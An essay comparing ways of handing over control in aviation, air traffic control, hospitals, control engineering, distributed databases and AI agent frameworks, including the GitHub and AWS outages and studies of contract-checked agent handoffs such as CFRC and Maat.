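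The incoming agent has little control over the transfer. LangChain requires a message "acknowledging" it, but describes that message as an artificial response. The developer's code supplies the message because an unanswered tool call in a language model's message history can cause errors. In a cockpit, this would be like the instructor saying both "You have the flight controls" and "I have the flight controls" without any confirmation from the student.

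The LangChain mechanism also has no step at which the incoming agent can refuse. The agent can pass the conversation back if the developer has given it a transfer tool, but only after it has taken control. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers attach structured data to a transfer and have the software validate it before running their own transfer code. This could catch a missing order number, but not a wrong one.

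Toolkits differ in how much of the conversation history they pass to the incoming agent. OpenAI's passes all of it by default, though developers can add a filter to change this. LangChain keeps the history when a single agent switches to a new role, but for transfers between separate agents, the developer must choose what to pass. LangChain suggests passing only the transfer request and its artificial reply, with a summary if the incoming agent needs more, because irrelevant reasoning can confuse the agent and adds to the cost.

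Developers can also keep the first agent in charge. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. The main agent calls a specialist as a tool, gets a result back and carries on. Docker uses "handoff" for giving the rest of the session to another agent and "transfer_task" for delegating only part of the work. Building this distinction into software is useful because people often leave it vague when they ask a colleague to "take care of" something.

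### Who has control, and whether the state is right

The obvious objection is that the procedure settles who has control but doesn't show that the state being handed over is right. Everyone in the Turkish Airlines cockpit knew that the captain was flying, but the thrust levers were at idle. The three calls contain no information about the aircraft. Similarly, an AI agent that receives a complete history also receives any mistakes in it.

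Advocates can reply that the state should be part of the procedure. Air traffic controllers already do this when one relieves another at a working position. The steps are in an appendix to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the order that US controllers work under. The FAA includes them because people brief in different ways and often forget things. It warns that "Major problems occur whenever there is a heavy reliance upon memory".

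The relief has four stages:

1. **Preview.** The incoming controller works through a checklist, reads the status displays, listens to the radio and matches the traffic against the flight information. They then tell the outgoing controller that the briefing can begin.
2. **Briefing.** The outgoing controller explains anything abnormal that the displays don't show, then covers the weather, the traffic and the communication status of each known aircraft (some facilities have equipment that indicates this). The incoming controller asks questions, and the outgoing controller must answer them completely.
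3. **Transfer.** The incoming controller states, or otherwise indicates, that they have assumed responsibility. The outgoing controller releases the position and makes a mental note of the time.
4. **Review.** The incoming controller verifies what they have learned and checks the equipment. The outgoing controller goes back over the checklist and notes for omissions, watches to see whether the other needs help, and signs off.

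The outgoing controller remains responsible after finishing the briefing, until the incoming controller makes the statement in the third stage. The outgoing controller later logs the time of that statement. The incoming controller must resolve any open questions before accepting, which gives them a reason to hold off that the receiving agent in a LangChain transfer doesn't have. Both controllers are equally responsible for making the briefing complete and accurate, so neither can blame a gap entirely on the other.

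This largely answers the objection. The incoming controller sees the traffic before hearing anyone's account of it, and the outgoing controller is still there when the checking starts. A controller describing the routine in AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard* also notices, before he gets his assignment, whether his colleagues are leaning back and chatting or hunched over their screens, a cue that would be hard to put on a form.

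The forms improve with experience. In 2011, after several incidents in which aircraft and controllers lost communication, the FAA added communication status to the briefing (*Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet*, 2011). The July 2026 change requires controllers to refer to their checklist during the relief. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* describes this rule slightly more strictly, as an instruction to display the checklist through every phase. The steps are the same across the country, but each facility writes its own checklist, so the items vary.

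Adding items to the list after things go wrong is sensible, because controllers who never saw those incidents will still ask the right questions. But the list works best against failures that have already happened. To catch a problem nobody has listed, the incoming controller relies on asking good questions and looking at the traffic. The FAA's procedure allows for both, so it already draws on the views that favour shared understanding and direct checks. I-PASS, a standard format for handing over hospital patients, is a better test than aviation of whether a fixed procedure reduces harm.

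The relief briefing also needs time. The FAA admits that a relief adds to controllers' workload, but tells them that they "should not rush or be influenced to rush". They can usually follow this advice because the outgoing controller keeps working the traffic until the incoming controller is ready.

Even the FAA shortens the procedure when there is no time. An instructor who needs to rescue the aircraft should take the controls without first offering to, and calmly announce, "I have the flight controls." The student must then let go, because an anxious student can be very strong and a struggle over the controls could be dangerous. This is probably the right rule for a training flight, but the instructor still has to work out what the student was doing.

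## The case for building a shared understanding

People who favour shared understanding think the most important thing to hand over is what the outgoing party was trying to do, and that a form conveys this poorly. They want the two parties to talk until they agree on what is happening, why, and what might happen next.

Building a shared understanding can be very quick. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) describe an operation on a weakened artery in a patient's brain. The senior anaesthetist had gone to check on another case when the patient's heart rate fell. The junior anaesthetist treated the problem, which made the heart beat too fast for a while, and paged his senior. The senior looked at the monitors as he came back in and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was racing. "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic,"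 said the junior. This told the senior that the heart had been too slow before it was too fast. Both knew that a fast heart was the safer of the two in this operation, so the junior could leave out the paragraph of explanation that a stranger would have needed.

### Hearing and understanding

The anaesthetists had a lot of *common ground*, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Clark and Brennan call adding to it *grounding*, which takes work from both sides. In a conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", and answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't managed to ask his question just by presenting it. Barbara also had to accept it by giving him some evidence that she knew what he meant.

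A listener may hear every word correctly without understanding what the speaker meant. *Readback*, in which the incoming party repeats what the outgoing party said, shows only that the words were heard correctly. This is often enough. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated back the telephone number they were given over 70% of the time, and a telephone number has no meaning beyond its digits. The same is true of an altitude or a dose, and "I have the flight controls" works for a similar reason. But a nurse who repeats "keep an eye on him tonight" hasn't shown that she knows what to look for. She shows much more understanding if she asks whether to call the surgeon when his temperature rises.

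A nod or an "uh huh" is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the listener thinks she has understood. Clark and Brennan consider a relevant next remark much stronger evidence. It also avoids the problem Halpern and Moses's generals had, where every acknowledgement needed another. A sensible answer accepts the question and moves the conversation on at the same time, so nobody has to acknowledge the question separately. The speakers also need less than the generals did, because they only have to believe, mutually, that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose.

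### How people lose common ground

Klein and colleagues describe common ground as continually eroding because people see different data, have different workloads and interpret a changing situation differently. They argue that no amount of procedure or documentation can fully prevent this, so a team has to keep noticing and repairing the gaps.

One of their examples is a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the air traffic control centre. The next centre responsible for the flight rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on its original one. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers there knew about the storms. They had incomplete information about the weather in that area and were concentrating on other routes. The dispatcher could have explained, but he had about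 30 other aircraft to look after and did not know that anyone had reconsidered the route. The aircraft was trapped south of the storms and circled until it ran low on fuel, and the crew decided to fly through the weather to Miami.

The second centre had received the new route without the reason for it. A reason is easy to leave off a form because the instruction looks complete without it. But the incoming party needs the reason to decide whether it can safely change the instruction.

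Klein and colleagues call this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, and it has four steps:

1. One party believes that the other knows something.
2. The other doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he is supposed to.
3. He therefore doesn't ask.
4. His failure to ask convinces the first party that he knows.

Talking doesn't always produce a shared understanding. In a flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge and asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he could keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

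The same pattern could make outgoing parties too confident. Relias Media's *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs* reports that interns (newly qualified doctors) overestimate how effective their handovers are. An intern whose colleague asks no questions can't easily tell whether the colleague has understood everything or missed something important.

The outgoing party may also misjudge what the incoming party needs. Birk, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Resident-led Implementation of a Standardized Handoff System*, surveyed 15 intensive-care nurses and 14 neurosurgery residents, the doctors in training who hand patients over to the nurses after surgery. All the nurses thought it important or critical to document promptly what fluids the patient had received, but only half of the residents did. The sample is far too small to rely much on the exact figures, but a resident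 who designed the handoff form alone might well have left out something that every nurse wanted.

### What each party owes the other

Klein and colleagues think people who work together enter into a *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination requires. They have to make their actions reasonably predictable, watch for misunderstandings and repair them. Anyone who intends to drop out must tell the others. Someone who receives a message should acknowledge it and indicate how they understood it and when they are ready to act on it.

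They illustrate the compact with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, so he plans to follow Alice, who does. If a friend arranges this for them, Bob can't be sure that Alice has agreed. When she turns down a series of side streets, he may decide she is lost and stop following. When he takes a wrong turn, she may decide he now knows the way and leave him. Alice and Bob would avoid this by agreeing directly. This is a good argument for having the outgoing and incoming parties meet, even if a supervisor could pass on the same facts.

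Klein and colleagues are less enthusiastic about asking the incoming party to report back. A speaker named Gary wanted a colleague to run a session in Vienna that he had given in Scotland, so he asked his assistant to send the colleague the "presentation". She sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, which were in another file and which she didn't think of as part of the presentation. The request seemed clear to her, so she had no reason to check it. Gary would have done better to tell her that his colleague was going to run the same session. This puts more of the burden on the outgoing party, who has to explain the purpose of a task as well as the task itself.

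### Handovers in four control rooms

People in some dangerous jobs do hand over mainly by talking. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, went back to field notes from four kinds of workplace:

| Setting | Hours of observation | Usual length of a handover conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control, Texas | 67 | 10 minutes |
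| Two nuclear power plants, Canada | 177 | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Railway dispatch centre, United States | 60 | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Ambulance dispatch centre, Toronto | 118 | 1 to 5 minutes |

Researchers looked for 21 handover strategies in four settings and found 19 of them in at least one. The missing two were readback and giving the information in the same order every time. Supporters of a fixed procedure would probably have expected to find those two first. In all four settings, the two people spoke face to face and the incoming person could ask questions. They also put off other work until they had finished, apart from monitoring the displays or the radio.

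Much of the talk was about things the displays left out or got wrong. Ambulance dispatchers didn't normally tell each other where the ambulances were, because a map showed them, but they did mention an ambulance whose satellite position was wrong or one with a broken stretcher. Someone reading a record can't count on spotting its mistakes. In 1995, surgeons in Tampa, Florida, amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King after a clerk entered the wrong leg in the booking. According to Patterson and colleagues, one contributing factor was that a nurse did not tell the next nurse at handover that the entry was wrong.

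Shuttle controllers also passed on their opinions about plans. One outgoing controller believed that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the shuttle's return to Earth, because the crew shouldn't have to rely on it. The decision at the time was to leave it on. A list of settings would have recorded only the decision. Because the incoming controller also heard the objection and the reason for it, he could argue the case if anyone reconsidered.

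Mission control used a briefing to catch misunderstandings at shift changes. After hearing from the outgoing controller and three incoming support staff, the new controller for the shuttle's mechanical systems briefed the incoming flight director while the outgoing shift listened and could correct him immediately. Like readback, this let the outgoing shift check his understanding, but it avoided readback's main weakness because he had to explain the situation in a way that was useful to somebody else. The outgoing controller then stayed for the rest of an hour's overlap and watched him work.

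Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of these strategies prevented errors. The observers had collected their notes for other purposes, so they may have missed some strategies and given others too much credit. The rooms also had large displays that showed the state of the system at a glance. Hospital staff usually lack such displays, as Patterson and colleagues point out, and have to convey more in words. They may therefore need a fixed order more than a shuttle controller does.

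Hospital researchers have used the list anyway. *Conceptualizing handover strategies at change of shift in the emergency department* (Lawrence, Tomolo and colleagues, 2008) studied a veterans' hospital in Ohio. Staff there used eight of the 21 strategies consistently, nine occasionally and four never. Incoming staff checked particular facts but never read back the whole handover.

Lawrence and colleagues object to the usual picture of a handover as a message that may get garbled between sender and receiver, because handovers also train newcomers, hold teams together and let somebody new look at the patient. A clearer message is therefore not always the remedy, and a standard form could unintentionally remove some of these other benefits. Cohen and Hilligoss, whom Birk and colleagues quote, define a hospital handover as an "exchange" of information, which also suggests that information should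 travel in both directions.

Handovers can combine forms and conversation. The I-PASS format, which the US health agency AHRQ concludes probably improves patients' outcomes, ends with the incoming clinician summarizing what they have heard. A form can also give two people something to look at together. Wears, a researcher quoted by Relias Media, suggests a short summary sheet with items such as what needs checking tonight.

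But a shared sheet is not the same as common ground. Klein and colleagues describe a brigade commander in a military exercise who saw an important event appear on a large shared map. He couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he radioed the staff member to point it out.

### A fresh look at the problem

A handover can also be a chance to find a mistake. People who have worked on a problem for hours may hold on to their first explanation even after the evidence contradicts it, and a newcomer is more likely to notice the contradiction. The Predator pilot's instructor, for example, spotted the misplaced controls that the pilot had missed.

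The incoming party can help build a shared understanding by questioning what the outgoing party tells them. During 16 shift changes among NASA staff who looked after the shuttle's mechanical systems, the incoming controllers asked 75 questions. Patterson and colleagues report that eight of these, or about one every two shift changes, were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The others opened a topic, asked for details or confirmed that the incoming controller had understood. Eight seems low, although justifying every statement would take too long. Questions that seek to detect errors also cannot be answered well on a form, because the answers depend on how the outgoing party came to believe what they wrote.

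The incoming party does not always ask questions. *Medical handovers*, a study of conversations between doctors handing over patients, finds that the outgoing doctor does most of the talking. During the opening parts of the handover, including the patient's medical history, the incoming doctor says little beyond short acknowledgements. Both doctors seem to regard these parts as a monologue.

That counts against the view that handovers are already conversations, but it is less clear that the doctors are handing over badly. The outgoing doctor delivers the history in small pieces, each ending on a slightly rising tone. The study interprets this as a way of keeping the floor, but Clark and Brennan describe people splitting up information in a similar way so that the listener can confirm each piece. The incoming doctor's "mm" may be enough confirmation for a routine history, though it would not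 be enough for an uncertain diagnosis.

Building a shared picture can conflict with taking a fresh look. A newcomer who listens carefully to a wrong account may come to believe it, as the officers on the McCain did when the helmsman reported a loss of steering. A sensible compromise is to look first and talk afterwards. US air traffic controllers do this when they preview the traffic before the briefing. In mission control, the railway centre and the nuclear plants, incoming staff scanned the recent log entries before the update, and at all four workplaces they looked at the current state of the system before or during the conversation. This gave them something of their own to compare with the outgoing party's account.

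### Finding the time to talk

The most serious practical problem is that a conversation takes up two people's time at once. Ten minutes is reasonable at a shift change, but the Turkish Airlines captain did not have that long. The outgoing party also has to understand the situation, which the copilots of Air France 447 no longer did when their captain came back.

For ordinary handovers, though, talking may take less effort than it seems. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the total effort that speaker and listener make together. Someone writing a note has to anticipate and explain everything the reader won't know, while a speaker can give a rough version and let the listener ask about whatever is unclear. Mistakes are also easier to correct in speech, whereas a misunderstanding in a letter may last until the next letter. But a reader can go back over a letter, so it makes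 sense to keep a written note for numbers and unfinished jobs even when the parties talk.

People can also share much of the information before a handover is needed. Mission control kept two people on call each day, one for each half of the day, and required each of them to get a 15-minute update. If something went wrong, they could take over quickly because they already knew most of the background. The updates take time every day, usually for an emergency that doesn't happen, but they leave less to explain during an emergency, when time is short.

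Sometimes the handover can also wait. In all four workplaces, staff finished short critical jobs before they transferred responsibility. In one exceptional case in mission control, they delayed the transfer for several hours because nobody had definitively diagnosed a fault in a power unit. Waiting only works if the outgoing party is still fit to continue. When somebody has to take over suddenly and has heard nothing beforehand, a clear procedure and a quick look at the controls are probably the best options available.

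### Asking questions of an AI agent

In 2004, Klein and colleagues doubted that software could be a full partner in this kind of work. Their example was a navigation service that couldn't work out the least confusing route for a traveller because it didn't know which landmarks the traveller would recognise. A language model can ask the traveller, so this part of their doubt is out of date.

Another of their examples, a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, has aged better. Pilots programmed altitude limits for a landing into the flight computer. Air traffic control then changed the runway but not the limits. When the pilots entered the new runway, the computer deleted the limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or never understood what had happened, and another 12 noticed too late to keep within the limits.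 A human copilot would have known that the limits still applied. The pilots expected the computer to keep applying them, and nothing prompted them to check.

Compaction can cause much the same problem when a summary omits a restriction that still applies. The session that wrote the summary stops, so its successor can reread the summary but can't ask the earlier session what it meant.

Developers could do better than this, because they can save a trajectory. A nurse who has gone home may be unreachable, but software could load an old trajectory into the model along with the successor's question. The model could look for details that the summary's writer hadn't thought worth including. To answer, it would have to process a long history again, which costs money and takes time, and it might overlook something if its context window is nearly full. A lead agent can have a similar exchange with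 a sub-agent if the software keeps the sub-agent's history after it reports.

Allowing questions would still leave the breakdown that Klein and colleagues describe, because the successor has to suspect that something is missing before it can ask. It would probably be more useful for the successor to state its plan and for the model to check it against the old trajectory before the successor acts. If the plan included tidying a folder that the user wanted left alone, the trajectory would contain the instruction not to. Mission control used a similar check, in which the outgoing controller listened to the new one brief the flight director and corrected any mistakes.

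## The case for checking the world rather than the account

Talking to the outgoing party helps only if that party is right, and an honest account can still mislead, as it did on the McCain. People who distrust accounts would rather have the incoming party look at the rudder, the file or the patient. Many would also have the system block any action until the evidence exists. A lock that prevents the transfer of control while the fuel lever is set to stop works even if a pilot in a hurry skips the checklist, as the Predator pilot did.

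Engineers who build automatic controls and databases have had to work this way, since most of their machines can't hold a conversation.

### Matching the output before the switch

Suppose an operator is heating a tank by hand, with the heater at 60% of full power, and wants to hand over to an automatic controller. A simple controller calculates its output like this:

u = K·e + I

Here *u* is the output, in this case the heater power. The error, *e*, is the gap between the temperature the operator wants (the setpoint) and the measured temperature. *K* is a constant that sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error. *I* is the integral term, a running total of the errors, so it carries the effect of everything the controller has responded to so far.

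If K is 5 and the tank is 2 degrees too cold, K·e is 10, so the controller must start with I = 50 to keep the heater at 60%. If it starts with I = 0, the heater drops from 60% to 10% at the handover, although the tank has not changed. The integral term would build up again, but the tank would cool in the meantime.

Engineers call the remedy *bumpless transfer*. *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on these controllers, defines it as making sure the two outputs coincide at the time of switching. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* gives the starting value as the manual output minus K·e, or 60 − 10 in this example. Rockwell Automation's industrial controllers do this calculation automatically, according to the company's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*.

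The incoming controller doesn't need the operator's reason for choosing 60. It reads the actual output and calculates the internal state that would have produced it. In *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a course notebook, the controller runs throughout manual operation and adjusts its integral term to match the real output. It is ready to take over for roughly the same reason as the on-call staff at mission control, who had kept up with events, but it gets its updates from the equipment.

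The same idea works for more complicated controllers. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a turbine with one controller for maximizing power and another for following a power target. When the turbine switches between them, the software gives the incoming controller the starting state that best fits the turbine's actual inputs and outputs just before the switch.

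A match shows only that the switch itself won't cause a jolt. If the operator had set the heater too high, the controller starts too high as well. The outputs can also match when the thermometer is faulty, because some value of I brings the total to 60 for any error it reports. An error of 2 needs I = 50, and an error of 10 needs I = 10. A controller that relied on the faulty altimeter at Schiphol could have passed this check too.

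Matching also doesn't settle what the controller should do next. An engineer who wrote to McMillan had found two definitions of bumpless transfer. In the first, which is by far the more common, the setpoint also moves to the current measurement, so the controller does nothing until something changes. In the second, the setpoint stays where it was and the controller starts closing the gap. Both avoid the jolt, but the first leaves the tank 2 degrees colder than the operator wanted. McMillan answered that the transfer should be smooth whatever the setpoint, and that the choice of setpoint depends on the process and what its operators need. Someone therefore has to know what the tank is for, and checking the heater won't reveal that, which is a point in favour of shared understanding.

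### Shutting out the previous holder

Matching the output protects the process from a bad start by the incoming party, but the danger can also come from an outgoing party that doesn't realise it has lost control. This happens when several programs can change the same file. A lock service gives one program at a time the right to make changes, usually as a *lease*, which expires after a set time so that a crashed program can't keep the lock forever.

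Kleppmann (2016), writing about locks shared between computers, shows how a lease can fail even if the lock service works perfectly:

1. Program A gets the lease and reads the file, then freezes. Many programs stop briefly to clear out unused memory, and such pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes.
2. The lease expires. Program B gets a new one and changes the file.
3. Program A resumes exactly where it stopped, unaware of the delay, and saves its outdated version over B's changes.

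If A checks its lease just before saving, the accident becomes rarer but is still possible, because A could freeze between the check and the save. A's request could also leave before the lease expires and arrive afterward. Kleppmann mentions an incident in which a network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

His solution is a *fencing token*, a number that the lock service increases every time it grants a lease. Suppose A's token is 33 and B's is 34. Each program sends its token with every change, and the storage system rejects any token lower than the highest it has already processed. When A resumes and tries to save with token 33, the storage system has already processed 34, so it rejects the change even though A still acts as if it has the lease.

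Fencing works even if the outgoing party does not give up control, whereas the pilots' three calls depend on the outgoing pilot letting go. Fencing also makes its check at the same place and time as the action, so the result cannot become outdated before the action occurs.

This still leaves a small gap, because the storage can't reject token 33 until it has received token 34. If B has read the file but not yet changed it, A's late save could still get through, and B would then overwrite it without seeing it. In an example from the software company Hazelcast, each new holder passes its token to the shared service after getting the lock. Doing this before reading anything would close the gap.

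A valid token proves that a program is the current holder, but not that it has the right information.

### A successor without the latest changes

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, learned this in October 2018. Each of its database clusters had a primary server that accepted changes and replicas that copied them. If the primary failed, a program called Orchestrator promoted another server to replace it.

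GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) says routine maintenance cut the connection between the company's main East Coast data centre and its network hub for 43 seconds. Orchestrator ran in several places, and the copies that could still reach one another formed a majority and moved the primaries to the West Coast.

This was a valid decision about who should have control, and GitHub confirms that Orchestrator behaved as configured. But the East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast. Once the connection returned, GitHub's applications began sending new changes to the West Coast. Each side now had data that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back.

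They decided to protect the data even if this meant a longer disruption. They paused some services, restored databases from backups and let the two sites catch up with each other. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. Relatively few changes had been stranded on the East Coast, with 954 in one of the busiest clusters. GitHub reported that it lost no user data, although staff were still reconciling some of it by hand more than a week later.

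A rule that a new primary must have every change the old one had accepted would have blocked this handover. Only the unreachable servers held the missing changes, so no West Coast server could have passed the check until the connection came back. A cluster can't save anything while it waits for a new primary. GitHub (2018) had explained this in an engineering article published four months before the incident, and it counted the time spent replacing a primary as an outage.

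With hindsight, refusing changes for 43 seconds would have been far better than a day of disruption, but nothing available to Orchestrator showed that the break would be so short. GitHub decided afterwards to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries in another region, partly because of the missing changes and partly because applications on the East Coast couldn't cope with the delay of sending every change across the country. Even a West Coast primary with complete data would therefore have caused trouble. The decision presumably means a longer wait if a whole region fails.

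### A check that had gone stale

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had a different problem in October 2025, when it made a check but acted on the result too late. The problem started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company kept those addresses current. One program regularly produced a new plan specifying which equipment each name should point to. Three others, called Enactors, independently applied the plans, so updates could continue if one failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

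On the night of October 19, an Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan to every name and started deleting old plans. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the name and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers had to repair it by hand and restored the DNS information after about two and a half hours, but problems in other services continued until the following afternoon.

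This is the same problem as Kleppmann's frozen program. The first Enactor's check was correct when made but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. Since the plans already had an order, the system could probably have prevented the accident by comparing their ages again as part of each update. The clean-up seems to have needed a different check, because it deleted a plan for being old while that plan was still in use.

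### Finishing a half-done job

AI agents need several of these protections at once. To save money, developers may have a cheap model do the routine part of a task and a more expensive one take over when the task gets difficult. By then, the cheap model's actions may already have had real effects. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this kind of handover called Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion, or CFRC.

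In their example, a user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. Then a second model takes over. It mustn't pay again or choose a different invoice, and it can't report success because nobody has sent the receipt.

What is fixed here is the choice of INV-42 and the payment. The choice became binding when the user confirmed it, before any money moved. What is owed is delivery of the receipt to the right person, with evidence that it arrived. Deng and colleagues write the requirements for the rest of the job as three conditions:

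Exec(σ; s) and Preserve(σ; F) and Complete(σ; O)

Here σ is the sequence of actions still to come, *s* is the state at the handover, *F* is the fixed progress and *O* is the set of open obligations. The remaining actions must be possible from the current state, must leave the fixed progress alone, and must meet every open obligation. A plan to attach a receipt file that doesn't exist would violate the first condition, paying twice would violate the second, and stopping after the payment would violate the third.

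CFRC first writes a contract that records what is fixed and what still has to be done. It builds the contract from the user's request, the trajectory, the current state, the available tools and the confirmations those tools returned, which Deng and colleagues call receipts. It freezes the contract before asking the second model for a plan.

The order matters because you can't tell from a plan what it leaves out. If the second model wrote its own task list and left out the receipt, its plan would still cover the whole list. A separate list avoids the weakness of letting the model ask questions, which relied on the model suspecting that something was missing.

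Next, the second model submits a plan for the rest of the job. Where possible, it develops the plan in an isolated copy of the environment, where it can try sending an email without anyone receiving it. The software accepts the plan only if it covers every obligation, uses only permitted tools, and doesn't repeat or reverse any of the fixed progress. A guard that checked one action at a time could stop a second payment, but it couldn't detect that the model had left out a required email. It might also detect that a later step was impossible only after earlier steps had done something irreversible.

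Finally, the software carries out the plan and checks the live confirmations. If one step sends the email and the next checks whether it arrived, the second step must use the ID from the real email, since the rehearsal's ID may differ. The job counts as finished only when real confirmations, not successes on the copy, cover every obligation. If an action fails partway through, the software stops without undoing what has already happened. Another attempt needs a new contract based on the new state.

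### Accuracy and cost

Deng and colleagues tested CFRC on five sets of tasks, including customer service for a shop and an airline. With GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5, it averaged 70.8% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, at an average of 34.6% of the cost. With GPT-5.6 Luna handing over to GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 70.8% against Sol's 70.0%, at 22.0% of the cost. These accuracy differences are too small to matter much, and Deng and colleagues call the quality comparable.

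The results were worse when Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to Sol, with the pair scoring 5.0 points below Sol alone at 57.4% of the cost. Deng and colleagues think this is because the result still depends on how well the cheap model did its part. If that model makes a bad choice, a contract that preserves earlier choices will preserve it too.

These averages include many tasks without a handover. The stronger model took part in about 60% of tasks on average, and in only 20% of the shop tasks. A comparison of different ways to take over from the same saved states is therefore more informative:

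| How GPT-5.5 takes over from GPT-5.4-mini | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| It simply continues | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| It gets a frozen contract, and software checks one action at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| It also plans the whole remainder | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Software also checks the whole plan and the live confirmations | 70.8% | $38.80 |

The most heavily checked version was the most accurate and the cheapest. Building the contracts cost only about $1 of the $38.80. According to Deng and colleagues, the contract saved the incoming model from looking up what was already known, and the checks stopped bad plans before they led to repeated attempts.

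The software rejected 43 plans in the audited records, 25 of them because they left an obligation uncovered. A guard that checks one action at a time would miss those 25 errors, so they are good evidence for checking whole plans. Only two of the 43 rejections were unnecessary.

### Rules written in advance

CFRC makes a new contract for each handover, while Maat, a system for teams of AI agents, uses one contract written beforehand for the whole workflow. That contract might set the largest discount an agent can offer or require that a patient's identity stay the same between agents. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks each handover against these rules.

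Elina (2026), in *Maat*, gives the example of an agent that applies a 40% discount when the contract allows 10%. The arithmetic is correct, so the next agent has no reason to question the price and would issue the invoice. Maat blocks the invoice. In a simulated insurance claim, it also stopped a payout of €1,310 that should have been €810. A checker made of fixed rules gives the same verdict every time, however fluently an agent explains a wrong price.

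Elina ran 522 trials across six simulated workflows, planting errors to see whether Maat would catch them. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six, but Elina withdrew that claim after an audit found that some of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever Maat stopped the work early, even if the work was correct. Elina then read all 94 halts. Maat had caught a planted error in 45 cases and a real error that nobody had planted in another 13. One halt was a reasonable request for help, and the remaining 35 were false alarms.

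| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, leaving out unexplained halts | Change in score, counting unexplained halts as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Business process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
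| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

An unexplained halt is one that the corrected scoring could not trace to a verified error. Leaving out trials with these halts makes Maat look better than it is, especially in hospital triage, where only nine of 25 pairs of trials remain. Counting them as complete failures is probably too harsh, since a person could review the halted work and let it continue. How useful Maat is depends largely on how quickly someone can do that review. In the triage workflow, where more than three quarters of the halts were wrong, staff might well start approving all halted work without checking it.

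Of the 35 false alarms, 22 occurred because a safety mechanism carried its record of failures from earlier trials into new ones, which switched Maat, the checker, to its strictest setting. That setting required agents to say where their information came from, but Maat recognised the answer only if it was in one particular place. In another eight cases, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information. In four more, it compared correctly denied claims with the amount due on a valid one.

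Elina reports fixing these faults but has so far tested the fixes only on saved outputs. CFRC's record of two unnecessary rejections in 43 looks much better, but the tasks were different and each system's developers did their own testing. Elina reasonably concludes that a badly written rule will be wrong in the same way every time. This at least makes the mistake easier to find.

### When checking does harm

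The most common objection is that there may be no time to check. The simpler checks mostly avoid this problem, because a machine can do them continuously before the handover or at the moment it acts. A controller that has been tracking the heater is ready immediately, and comparing two tokens takes almost no time. CFRC saved money in the tests, but it delays the start because the model has to plan and rehearse the entire remainder of the task before its first live action. That delay would be acceptable for an invoice but far too long for a stalling aircraft.

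Blocking also works only when it is safe to do nothing for a while. A database can reject changes for a minute, but a ship keeps moving during the wait.

The later stages of Amazon's outage show how checks can prolong an emergency. AWS uses leases to track the physical servers where customers rent computing power, and it won't start new rentals on a server that has no lease. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When it came back, there were so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before they could finish, and the retries added to the backlog. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. They took about three hours to restore all the leases, although existing rentals had stayed healthy throughout.

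Next, automatic health checks began to fail on working equipment because the system had put new machines into service before their network settings arrived. The system responded by taking healthy capacity out of use. Engineers restored the capacity by switching off the automatic response to failed checks. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity these failures can remove at once, which seems wise for any check that can trigger action automatically.

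Kleppmann reasonably suggests choosing checks according to the harm a failed lock could cause. If the worst result is that someone gets the same email twice, a simple lock will do. If the failure could corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose, the system should use fencing. CFRC makes a similar distinction by holding back only live actions that change something, so the incoming model can still inspect the situation without restriction.

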